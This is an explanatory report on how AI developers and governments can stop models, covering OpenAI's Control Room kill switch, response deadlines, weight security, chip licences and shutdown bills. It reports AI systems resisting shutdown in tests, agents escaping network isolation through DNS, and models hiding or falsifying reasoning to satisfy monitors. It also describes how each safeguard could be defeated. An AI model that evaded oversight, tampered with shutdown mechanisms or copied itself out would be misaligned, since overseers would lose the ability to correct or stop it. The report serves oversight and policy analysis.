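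The 35-second delay comes from a cache, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The engines handle so many requests that they reuse recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each request. A terminated job can therefore keep running briefly on an old permission. The delay matters little for one agent, but a large group can do a lot in that time. If 700 agents, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 1.2 million tokens in 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero.

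OpenAI put the check in the engines because its research code is decentralised and changes often, while the engines are few and similar, as Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). The switch therefore works even if the job or the model doesn't cooperate. This matters because some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in a minority of tests that Palisade Research ran in 2025, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row*. To keep running, a model would have to tamper with Control Room or find an engine that doesn't consult it.

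Simply disabling Control Room wouldn't help the model, because the engines reject every request while it is down. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already covered research on the most advanced models in November, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other jobs within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. In July, its staff found one more version of their most dangerous model ten days after the first alert. A central register should make such a search much faster, as long as the checks find any unregistered jobs.

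Control Room is also partly a standing restriction, because no research job that uses agents should start without an approved safety case, even if nobody suspects the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI admits that its safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

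### Where the time goes

If every step takes as long as OpenAI's targets allow, the model stops about an hour after the monitoring system surfaces the activity:

| Stage | Time allowed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting staff | 30 minutes | 49.5% |
| Ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 49.5% |
| Cutting off the model's output | 35 seconds | 1% |
| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 100% |

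Eliminating the last delay would therefore save only about 1% of the time. Alerting staff two minutes sooner would save more than three times as much.

The hour also doesn't include the time before a problem is detected. For the most advanced training runs, the AI reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving to checks no more than 30 minutes apart, NDTV Profit reports. Under that schedule, an agent that misbehaved just after a check could have about 90 minutes before it had to stop.

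The new rule would have been enough on 19 July, because staff would have paused the agents about half an hour after the alert, and the agents took nearly four hours to gain full control of a machine. But an agent that needed only 20 minutes to do permanent damage could still finish before the rule required anyone to act.

But staff don't always meet the deadlines. On 20 September, a month after OpenAI published the deadlines, an agent in training was trying to find out who wrote a blog post. It got round the network restrictions through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring caught this about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours,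 although under the August rule staff should have paused it about 45 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot.

OpenAI hadn't yet announced Control Room, so part of the delay may have been technical. But the company responded by revising its procedures for intervention, which suggests that people were slow to decide or to carry out the decision. OpenAI also found that some alerts in similar cases had been misleading. An agent's failure to get the information it requested was taken as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside world, even though its requests had gone out.

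Automation could remove much of the human delay. In September, OpenAI told Congress it wanted its monitoring to shut down activity automatically when a problem was serious enough, according to Digital Trends. By November, jobs stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). With that rule and Control Room, the September run could have stopped after about 16 minutes. But an automatic stop fails if the monitor misjudges the case, and the monitors had rated some of the other DNS cases as less serious than OpenAI expected.

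Automatic stops also make false alarms more disruptive. If only one serious alert in 20 is correct, the system halts 19 harmless jobs for each dangerous one. This may be acceptable in research, where staff can often restart a job from a saved point. It would be much harder to accept for a model that hospitals or banks were using.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published any independent tests of Control Room, or said how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35-second figure is therefore OpenAI's own, and Control Room had been public for less than a month by early December.

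### What the switch doesn't reach

Control Room covers research. The models that OpenAI's customers use run on a separate, more centralised system, and Raj reports that OpenAI already has tools to take those models down. OpenAI hasn't given a comparable time limit for taking them down.

Even in research, the switch cuts off only the model's output, and CIOL notes that the rest of a job may keep running. If an agent has written an ordinary program that copies files every hour, that program can keep running without the model. Staff have to find and stop it separately, and replace any passwords the agent has taken.

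Another kind of switch blocks an agent's credentials instead of shutting down the model. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. This could help a business that uses someone else's model, since the business can't switch off the developer's servers. But the business can only block credentials it controls, so the switch wouldn't stop an agent that had obtained others.

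Most businesses seem poorly prepared. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% it had forecast.

Anthropic has said less than OpenAI about how it would halt a model. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert people, but that the company has concentrated more on testing whether monitors notice sabotage than on automatic shutdown. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models while its existing safeguards held. That argument doesn't cover how quickly it could stop them.

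Google DeepMind appears not to have published a comparable account. Both companies can presumably cut off models on servers they control, but OpenAI could also do that in July and still took hours to do it.

### When somebody copies the weights

A stolen model runs on an engine that does not need Control Room's permission to run it. The developer also can no longer monitor that copy, retrain it or limit its tools. multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* distinguishes theft by people from self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out. A human thief may at least want to control the copy, but a model that has copied itself out may have nobody in charge of it.

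A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original file unchanged, so the developer may not notice the theft, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024. The company could then shut down its own servers and wrongly believe it had stopped the model.

Limits on outgoing data can give a company more time to notice that a model is being copied. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. Someone could copy them out over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes, well within the hour that OpenAI's rules allow for a response. If the company let only 20 gigabytes a day leave the servers, the same copy would take 100 days. The limit has to cover every route out, including physical ones such as a disk in someone's bag.

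The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND set out five levels. They identified 38 distinct methods of attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive was a co-author. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, explains three of the levels:

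- Level 1 protects only against amateurs.
- Level 3 is for more advanced threats, such as organised cybercriminals and insiders.
- Level 5 is for a company that is a priority target of a state's hackers.

According to the talk, AI companies don't say publicly which level they have reached. Level 5 is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn it into requirements for data centres, describes attackers whose expertise may be years ahead of anything publicly known. multipliercg reports that the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to develop a standard that AI companies could adopt.

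OpenAI's public claims in 2026 are more limited. It says it has designed its network so that breaking into one research job, or one service that supports it, isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access. These changes address weaknesses that its agents used in July, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a state could steal the weights.

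### Copying a model without its weights

People can also reproduce some of a model's abilities through distillation, which trains another model on text the original has produced. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained this way can gain dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. Shutting down the original would leave the new model running.

A model's private reasoning is especially useful for training a rival model, because it contains steps that the final answer omits. OpenAI had automated attackers try to extract this reasoning. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. If these rates held, someone who needed 100,000 pieces of reasoning would have to make about 50 million attempts against the newer model, compared with 185,000 against the older one.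 That many requests would be hard to hide. But customers still need to see the model's answers, and a rival model can be trained on those too.

Know-how is harder to guard than weights or private reasoning. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the methods for building a better model are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. The report lists 44 ways these secrets could leak. A company could keep its weights safe and still leak the knowledge that would let someone else build a similar model, which the company could not control.

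### Models that anyone can download

Once the developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, it can't recall them or require users to install a safer version. Users can also train their own copies further, which may remove the developer's safeguards.

Faults in open-weight models have to be detected almost entirely before release. If testers find a serious fault before the weights are published, the developer can still fix it or keep the weights private, but after publication the developer can only warn people. A developer could reduce this risk by first offering the model on its own servers and watching how people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave a limited group access first and discovered faults that their tests had missed.

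The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, which limits how long a closed developer can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. If the gap were six months, and a company restricted access to a dangerous model in January, someone might publish an equally capable one in July. The restriction couldn't prevent that release, but it would give others half a year to prepare.

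The delay may help more against misuse than against misalignment. A dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, will probably appear in any sufficiently capable model, but a particular hidden aim may not, because another developer would train its model differently. Stopping one misaligned model could therefore remove the danger from its hidden aim altogether, provided nobody had copied the model.

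### No single plug

A developer can turn off its own servers, but Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so turning off one machine would not stop them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that people would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, Axios reports. If each licence lasted a week, for example, and the licensing authority learned that someone was running a stolen model on a set of chips, it could refuse to renew their licences, and the model would stop within seven days. Shorter licences would stop it sooner, but a fault in the licensing system would then quickly shut down legitimate users as well.

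Chip licences would work on copies that the developer can't reach, but somebody would still have to detect each copy and work out which chips it was using. Refusing licences to all chips would avoid that search, but it would also stop all the AI that depended on them.

Partial coverage would provide much less protection than the share of chips covered suggests. If 90% of advanced chips needed a licence, a rogue model could still run on the other 10%, because one model needs only a tiny share of the world's chips. CNAS therefore says that countries with access to the technology would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips have the mechanism. Chips already in use might keep working without it for years.

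According to CNAS, versions of the technology for making chips enforce limits on their own use exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues, however, found no working prototype of such chips in 2025. These findings may be compatible, since a chip that checks for a licence in normal use could still fail when its owner tampers with it.

Some people in the industry also want hardware switches inside a company's own data centres. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in September 2025 that safety software is built on the assumption that the hardware will work as intended and that people can cut the power, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. He called for real-time kill switches in clusters of AI chips and constant hardware monitoring. Control Room works in the software that runs the models, so it doesn't by itself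 address his concern. A hardware switch would give OpenAI a second way to stop a model that had taken over that software.

### How capable a model each safeguard could stop

OpenAI ties its safeguards to levels of capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. These levels determine when safeguards have to be in place. They don't establish how capable a model would have to be to defeat them, so any such estimate is partly a matter of judgement:

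| Safeguard | What it can probably stop | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert and pause rules | Agents that need more than 60 to 90 minutes to do lasting harm | A faster agent, or staff who miss the deadline |
| Control Room | Present models that run on OpenAI's research engines | A copy elsewhere, or a model that can tamper with the switch |
| Network isolation | Models that can't find unknown flaws in it | Models like those that got out in July and September 2026 |
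| Weight security at level 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | States, or a model with similar hacking skills |
| Weight security at level 5 | The most capable states | A model that is better at hacking than any state |
| Chip licences, if hardened | Copies running on licensed chips | Unlicensed chips or tampering |

RAND's levels describe human attackers, so they are only a rough guide to what a model could do. A model working inside a company starts out more like an insider than an outside hacker, because it already has an account, some permissions and access to internal services. A company would therefore probably need at least level 3 security to help against a model trying to copy itself out. Models with critical hacking abilities may require something closer to level 5, which no company is known to have reached.

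As its models get stronger, OpenAI further restricts what they can use and tests the barriers harder. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI on 18 November, explains that its most advanced training runs have no live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment by trying to break it. These tests can expose flaws before an agent exploits them for real. They are less informative if a model deliberately holds back, and OpenAI will have to repeat them with each more capable model.

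## Do warnings lead companies and governments to act?

OpenAI can now cut off a research model within 35 seconds, but people still have to decide when to do so or choose in advance which alarms will trigger it automatically. The earlier formula included that decision in r, the chance that a developer stops an attempt it has detected. r is the product of w, the chance that someone with authority orders a halt, and k, the chance that the halt then works. If w is 0.5 and k is 0.95, r is about 0.48. A perfect switch would raise r only to 0.5, while raising w to 0.6 instead would raise r to 0.57.

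### Early catches and visible failures

Ryan Greenblatt thinks catching a model's bad behaviour early makes a useful response more likely, because it produces evidence. A critic of AI control research disagreed in an online exchange, arguing that in aviation, people often knew about a danger for years and governments acted only after passengers had died. A company's safety team that catches a model starting an unauthorised copy of itself may fix the security hole and carry on, and the public may never hear of it. The critic doubted that any company would shut down over such a finding.

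On this view, good safeguards could do harm. They would prevent the small and medium-sized accidents that might frighten governments into acting, so the first accident the public saw could be a catastrophe. The critic would rather have visible accidents early, while AI systems are still fairly weak, even if the response is clumsy.

Greenblatt replied that the most dangerous behaviour wouldn't be visible. A model that wanted power could sabotage safety research, run a hidden copy of itself inside the company or manipulate the staff. If the company didn't catch this, nobody would. An escape might provoke a stronger reaction if people discovered it later, but Greenblatt expected a capable model to avoid causing obvious damage until it had a good chance of winning. A public accident at that point would be too late to be a useful warning.

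So the dispute depends partly on whether AI accidents will grow gradually or go straight from hidden to disastrous, and partly on who finds out when a company catches a fault early. Suppose a catch that stays inside the company has a 5% chance of leading to lasting change, and a public disaster has a 50% chance. Fourteen catches would then have about a 51% chance together, without anyone suffering a disaster. But if managers patch every fault and forget it, a hundred catches may achieve no more than one. Publishing the catches would answer much of the critic's objection, because outsiders could then press for a response before anyone was hurt.

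### What companies and governments did in 2026

| Who | Warning | Action | Delay | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Security concerns about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals from using them, so Anthropic disabled both for everyone | Days after launch | 18 days |
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be critically good at hacking | Paused some reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned run | At least eight weeks after staff first saw signs in May | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
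| Anthropic | Break-ins during tests, disclosed in July | Paused some cyber tests and higher-risk training tasks | About three months after the first break-in, which nobody had noticed | Several weeks; some tasks were still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI | An agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September | Stopped the run and paused similar work on its most capable models | Two and a half hours for the run | Until 1 October |
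| OpenAI | Poor results for GPT-6.1 Astra in alignment tests | Shelved its October release | Acted before release | A successor came out in November |
| Anthropic | No particular incident | Delayed pretraining of its next model | Does not apply | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff fears about unreleased models, reported on 24 November | No new halt in response by early December | Does not apply | Does not apply |

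The first OpenAI pause supports the critic. The company's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June but didn't stop anything. OpenAI slowed down only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other unnamed services. A second warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

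The September pause looks more like what Greenblatt predicted. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent sent questions to a public chatbot, a trivial incident compared with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected run, even though that run's rewards already penalised escapes of this kind.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI explained that its safety case relied on two assumptions, that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The small incident had a large effect because it disproved the first assumption, so the written argument for continuing no longer held. In June, by contrast, the staff had no written rule about the message board and let the test go on. Writing such assumptions down beforehand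 probably makes people more willing to act on a minor warning, because they don't have to argue from scratch about whether it matters.

But the September pause came only two months after a very public failure. OpenAI might have dismissed the same incident in May. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right. The public failure may have made the company willing to act, and it then acted on a problem that its monitors had caught early.

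OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before the public had seen any failure. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. This is the clearest case in which detection alone changed a release. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving the model, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the company planned to keep improving the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

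### Anthropic's changing position

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the new version replaces this commitment with published goals, and that the company will grade itself against them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

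On 14 August, Anthropic argued that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described this as a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company.

That contrast was partly mistaken. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that after the July incidents it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it had also stopped outside cyber tests of those models and briefly stopped its own. Some of these pauses were probably in force when Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a full pause unnecessary. That argument is consistent with the pauses if pausing the riskiest tasks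 counts as one of the safeguards. But outsiders comparing the companies in August had to rely on announcements, because they couldn't see what either company had actually stopped.

Nolan reports that Anthropic had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before it discovered the break-ins. According to Axios, each team had to meet set security standards before returning to its old work. A condition like this is harder to abandon than a fixed number of weeks, because teams can't meet it just by waiting.

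Anthropic's longest delays didn't follow an alarm. Amodei has said that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Staff and a small group of customers could use a version of it during that time, so the delay limited who had access. The delay in pretraining, from November to January, is meant to improve weight security and alignment. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted it.

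A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if Anthropic's lead is only about three months, but outsiders can't confirm that the company is making it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic's statements to investors are some evidence against this. In October it had told them in a share prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. For this reason Tech Trenches, though scathing about the delay in other respects, accepts that the company rescheduled something.

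None of the companies' voluntary pauses took away a product that customers were already using. The September pause left ChatGPT and OpenAI's public programming interface running, and Anthropic released new models in September and November. Companies have shown that they will give up weeks of research time and a planned release, but no case has yet tested whether one would stop training for a year or withdraw a model that brings in billions of dollars. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

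### Employees who doubt that weeks are enough

Some of the people who work most closely with the strongest models want much more than a short pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the monitors. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely.

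Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Several employees feared that executives would put profit first and no longer understood how serious the risks were. The sources were anonymous, so nobody can check what they said about particular models or tell how many of their colleagues agree. Still, people who work with the models know things that outsiders don't, and they have little to gain financially from frightening their own companies' investors.

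Neither company announced a new halt in response. Anthropic pointed to its delay in pretraining, which it had decided on before the report appeared. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

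Employees can also put pressure on a company by leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it hadn't paused. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people concerned with safety or ethics had recently left. But resignations also remove the people most likely to argue for a halt the next time.

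### What the US government can order now

Before the summer's attacks, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June. A week later, the government showed that it could quickly take a model away.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't readily sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer that evening.

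The government said its concern was national security. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited a new assessment of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means goods reaching people who aren't allowed to have them. The order was therefore about who might get the models, and the government didn't accuse either model of pursuing its own aims. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards.

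This is good evidence that officials can act fast when they have a legal power and a concern they already understand, but weaker evidence that they would act on a warning about misalignment, which is harder to explain and prove. The order was also clumsy, since it was about foreigners but cut off Americans too. Such an order might not help against a model that the company uses only in its own laboratories with American staff, because nothing would be exported.

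| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | In force | Let the Commerce Department restrict foreign access to a model |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since 2 June | Sets up a voluntary federal review of the most capable models before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Would require shutdown mechanisms and let the government order their use |
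| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | Would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Proposed; the Senate blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September | Another bill intended to keep people in control of advanced AI |

The executive order allows federal evaluators up to 30 days with a model before its release, but only if the developer agrees. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using secret criteria, and that the order forbids treating the review as a licence. For the first 12 days after launch, the White House nevertheless limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to partners it had vetted. The government can evidently influence a release without a specific law, but a company has no legal duty to follow a voluntary process.

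### The shutdown bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They also cited the June suspension and the restrictions on Sol, and called export law an awkward tool for the purpose. The attack may have affected the bill's timing, but those earlier events had already given them a reason to write it.

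According to AI Central, the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most capable models. After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to take any of these steps against a system judged capable of catastrophic harm, even if the developer was unwilling. Developers would also have to report serious incidents and preserve the model's weights and records for investigators.

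The bill covers a company if it earns at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. It would apparently not cover a new company with a dangerous model and no sales.

Companies that defied an order would pay up to $20 million a day. For a company that just met the revenue threshold, this is about 15 times what the model earns in a day. But the maximum fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, and a company that earned more than that from a model would give up more in revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. It would have other reasons to obey, including its reputation and the risk of further legal action. Even so, a penalty set as a share of revenue would remain an effective deterrent as AI companies grow.

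The sponsors say 86% of the public supports a guaranteed ability to shut AI down, but none of these bills had become law by early December. ITPro reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, eight days after the Senate blocked the attempt to rush through a bill of the same name. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that the present Congress doesn't pass before it ends in January.

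Public attention and support from both parties have produced proposals quickly, but binding law has been slow to follow. This is evidence that a visible failure would not be enough to make institutions act, at least when it kills nobody. The comparison with aviation could still hold, because the accidents that led to new rules there were far worse.

### Competition and revenue

A company may believe that stopping alone would make the world less safe. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagined a developer that gives itself an 80% chance of building powerful AI safely and its rivals a 60% chance. If it stops, a rival builds the system instead, so even very worried people would see stopping as a mistake.

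This reasoning also makes the developer less likely to act on a warning. Suppose it learns that a training method everyone uses is more dangerous than it thought, and lowers both estimates by 15 percentage points. Its own chance is now 65% and its rivals' 45%, so it has the same reason to continue. It would change its decision only if it believed the fault was worse in its own models. Developers also have a motive to overrate themselves, and two rivals could each use this argument to justify racing the other.

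A clause that OpenAI added to its rules in 2025 allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, AiNews reports. Such a clause can lead one company to weaken its safeguards when another releases a system without them. OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

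Shareholders' reactions have so far been unclear. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They fell below their initial price in early trading on the day Mills's report appeared, and rose about 7% on the day Amodei's essay drew attention to the six-week training delay. Investors may dislike bad news about safety more than a delay, but the rise is weak evidence for this because index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches notes.

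### Evidence that people can dispute

Warnings are easier to ignore when the tests disagree. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the company's most aligned model to date, partly because it never tried to cheat in a test based on the Hugging Face attack. But the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings could be accurate, since a model may behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another. A company that wants to release such a model can cite the favourable result, even if critics cite the unfavourable one.

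Even an undisputed finding may not lead to a halt. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra's hacking ability was at "Critical", the highest level OpenAI defines, and it released the model that month with extra safeguards. The release followed OpenAI's rules, but the company still judges for itself whether the safeguards are adequate, and it has an interest in selling the model.

Safety and usefulness can also conflict within one model. Customers want a model that keeps working on hard tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on them, but more inclined to exceed its authority. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the right balance is difficult to find. Executives could reasonably conclude from the same test results that the model was a better worker or that it was more dangerous.

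In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the leading companies already test their models and bring in outside testers, but that this doesn't give the tests any "teeth". A stronger detector would add evidence, but it wouldn't oblige companies to act on it. Companies could give a test consequences by stating in advance which result would stop the release and letting an outside evaluator announce whether the model reached it.

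### Customers who depend on the model

Halting research mainly hurts the company doing the research, whereas switching off a released model also hurts the customers who use it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt businesses' work overnight. Small companies may suffer most, because they are more likely to rely on a single model, according to Darren Guccione of Keeper Security.

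The June suspension didn't test this obstacle much, because customers had only a few days to build anything around Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and could go back to what they had used the week before. A similar order against a model that customers had relied on for two years would meet far more resistance.

Developers depend on their models too. When OpenAI resumed the research it had stopped after the July attack, it prioritized safety and alignment projects, because the halt had interrupted those as well. A long halt could therefore delay the research needed to end it, unless the company kept an older, better-understood model available for that research.

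Customers can make a shutdown less disruptive by preparing for one. Barlet and Guccione advise businesses to list which of their important processes use AI, arrange alternatives and avoid relying on one supplier. An alternative helps only if the shutdown order wouldn't stop it too. Two products built on the same model would stop together, and two models from different companies might too if regulators found the same fault in both. For essential services, the safer fallback is working without AI, which staff would have to practise while the model is still running.

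## What each investment costs and how long it takes

Practising working without AI mainly takes up a business's staff time. Other safeguards use a lot of computing power, delay research or take years to build, and some will stop working when more capable models arrive. Published figures are scarce, and most come from people who build or promote the safeguard.

### What the 20% for monitoring means

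OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it expanded in August 2026 uses compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computation a model does to produce output, not the computation that adjusts its weights. Reinforcement learning involves both, because a model has to attempt a task before the developer can reward it.

The 20% is therefore a share of the computing power that the monitored jobs use to produce output (inference), not of OpenAI's budget or its total computing power. If a company had 1,000 units of computing power, used 400 for inference and monitored a quarter of that inference, monitoring would take another 20 units. That is 20% of the monitored inference, 5% of all inference and 2% of the total.

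The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't convert the percentage into dollars. OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between jobs. A model that often looks suspicious should cost more to monitor, because its behavior triggers the more expensive AI investigators more often.

Monitoring costs more as people use more agents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. At the same 20% of inference cost, monitoring that researcher's agents would cost about $120 a day. If monitoring comes to need as much computing power as Barak thinks it may, 20% will be too low for later models.

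### Lost research time

OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, which brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research, but the company gave no figure. Four weeks after staff cut off outgoing network access in July, a significant number of jobs involving Astra had yet to move to the new systems.

Halting a model can also leave expensive chips idle. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists lost computing time among the factors that complicate containment decisions. If a cluster costs $10 million a day, a two-week halt wastes $140 million when nothing else can run on it. A false alarm that stops the whole cluster for an hour wastes about $400,000. A switch that stops only the suspicious job, as OpenAI's Control Room does, makes false alarms much cheaper, so staff can act on weaker evidence.

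### How long the strongest weight security would take

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet achieve Level 5. They expected some of the work to take years but gave no total. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a figure of five years of research and development.

Later estimates are shorter, partly because they describe smaller goals. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a two- to three-year US government effort to make Level 5 an available option. Full-scale data centres would follow successful prototypes and cost tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 Task Force wants the option to exist by 2028 or 2029, and companies to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore concentrates on things that nobody can add quickly, such as secure buildings,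 chips with built-in protection and procedures for vetting staff.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the most optimistic, but it covers only data centres that run finished models. RAND says these "can be built today with proven technologies", including data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Training is harder to isolate, because researchers keep changing the code and may spread the work over several sites. Such a data centre could protect a model that a government agency uses, but not the training of that model's successor.

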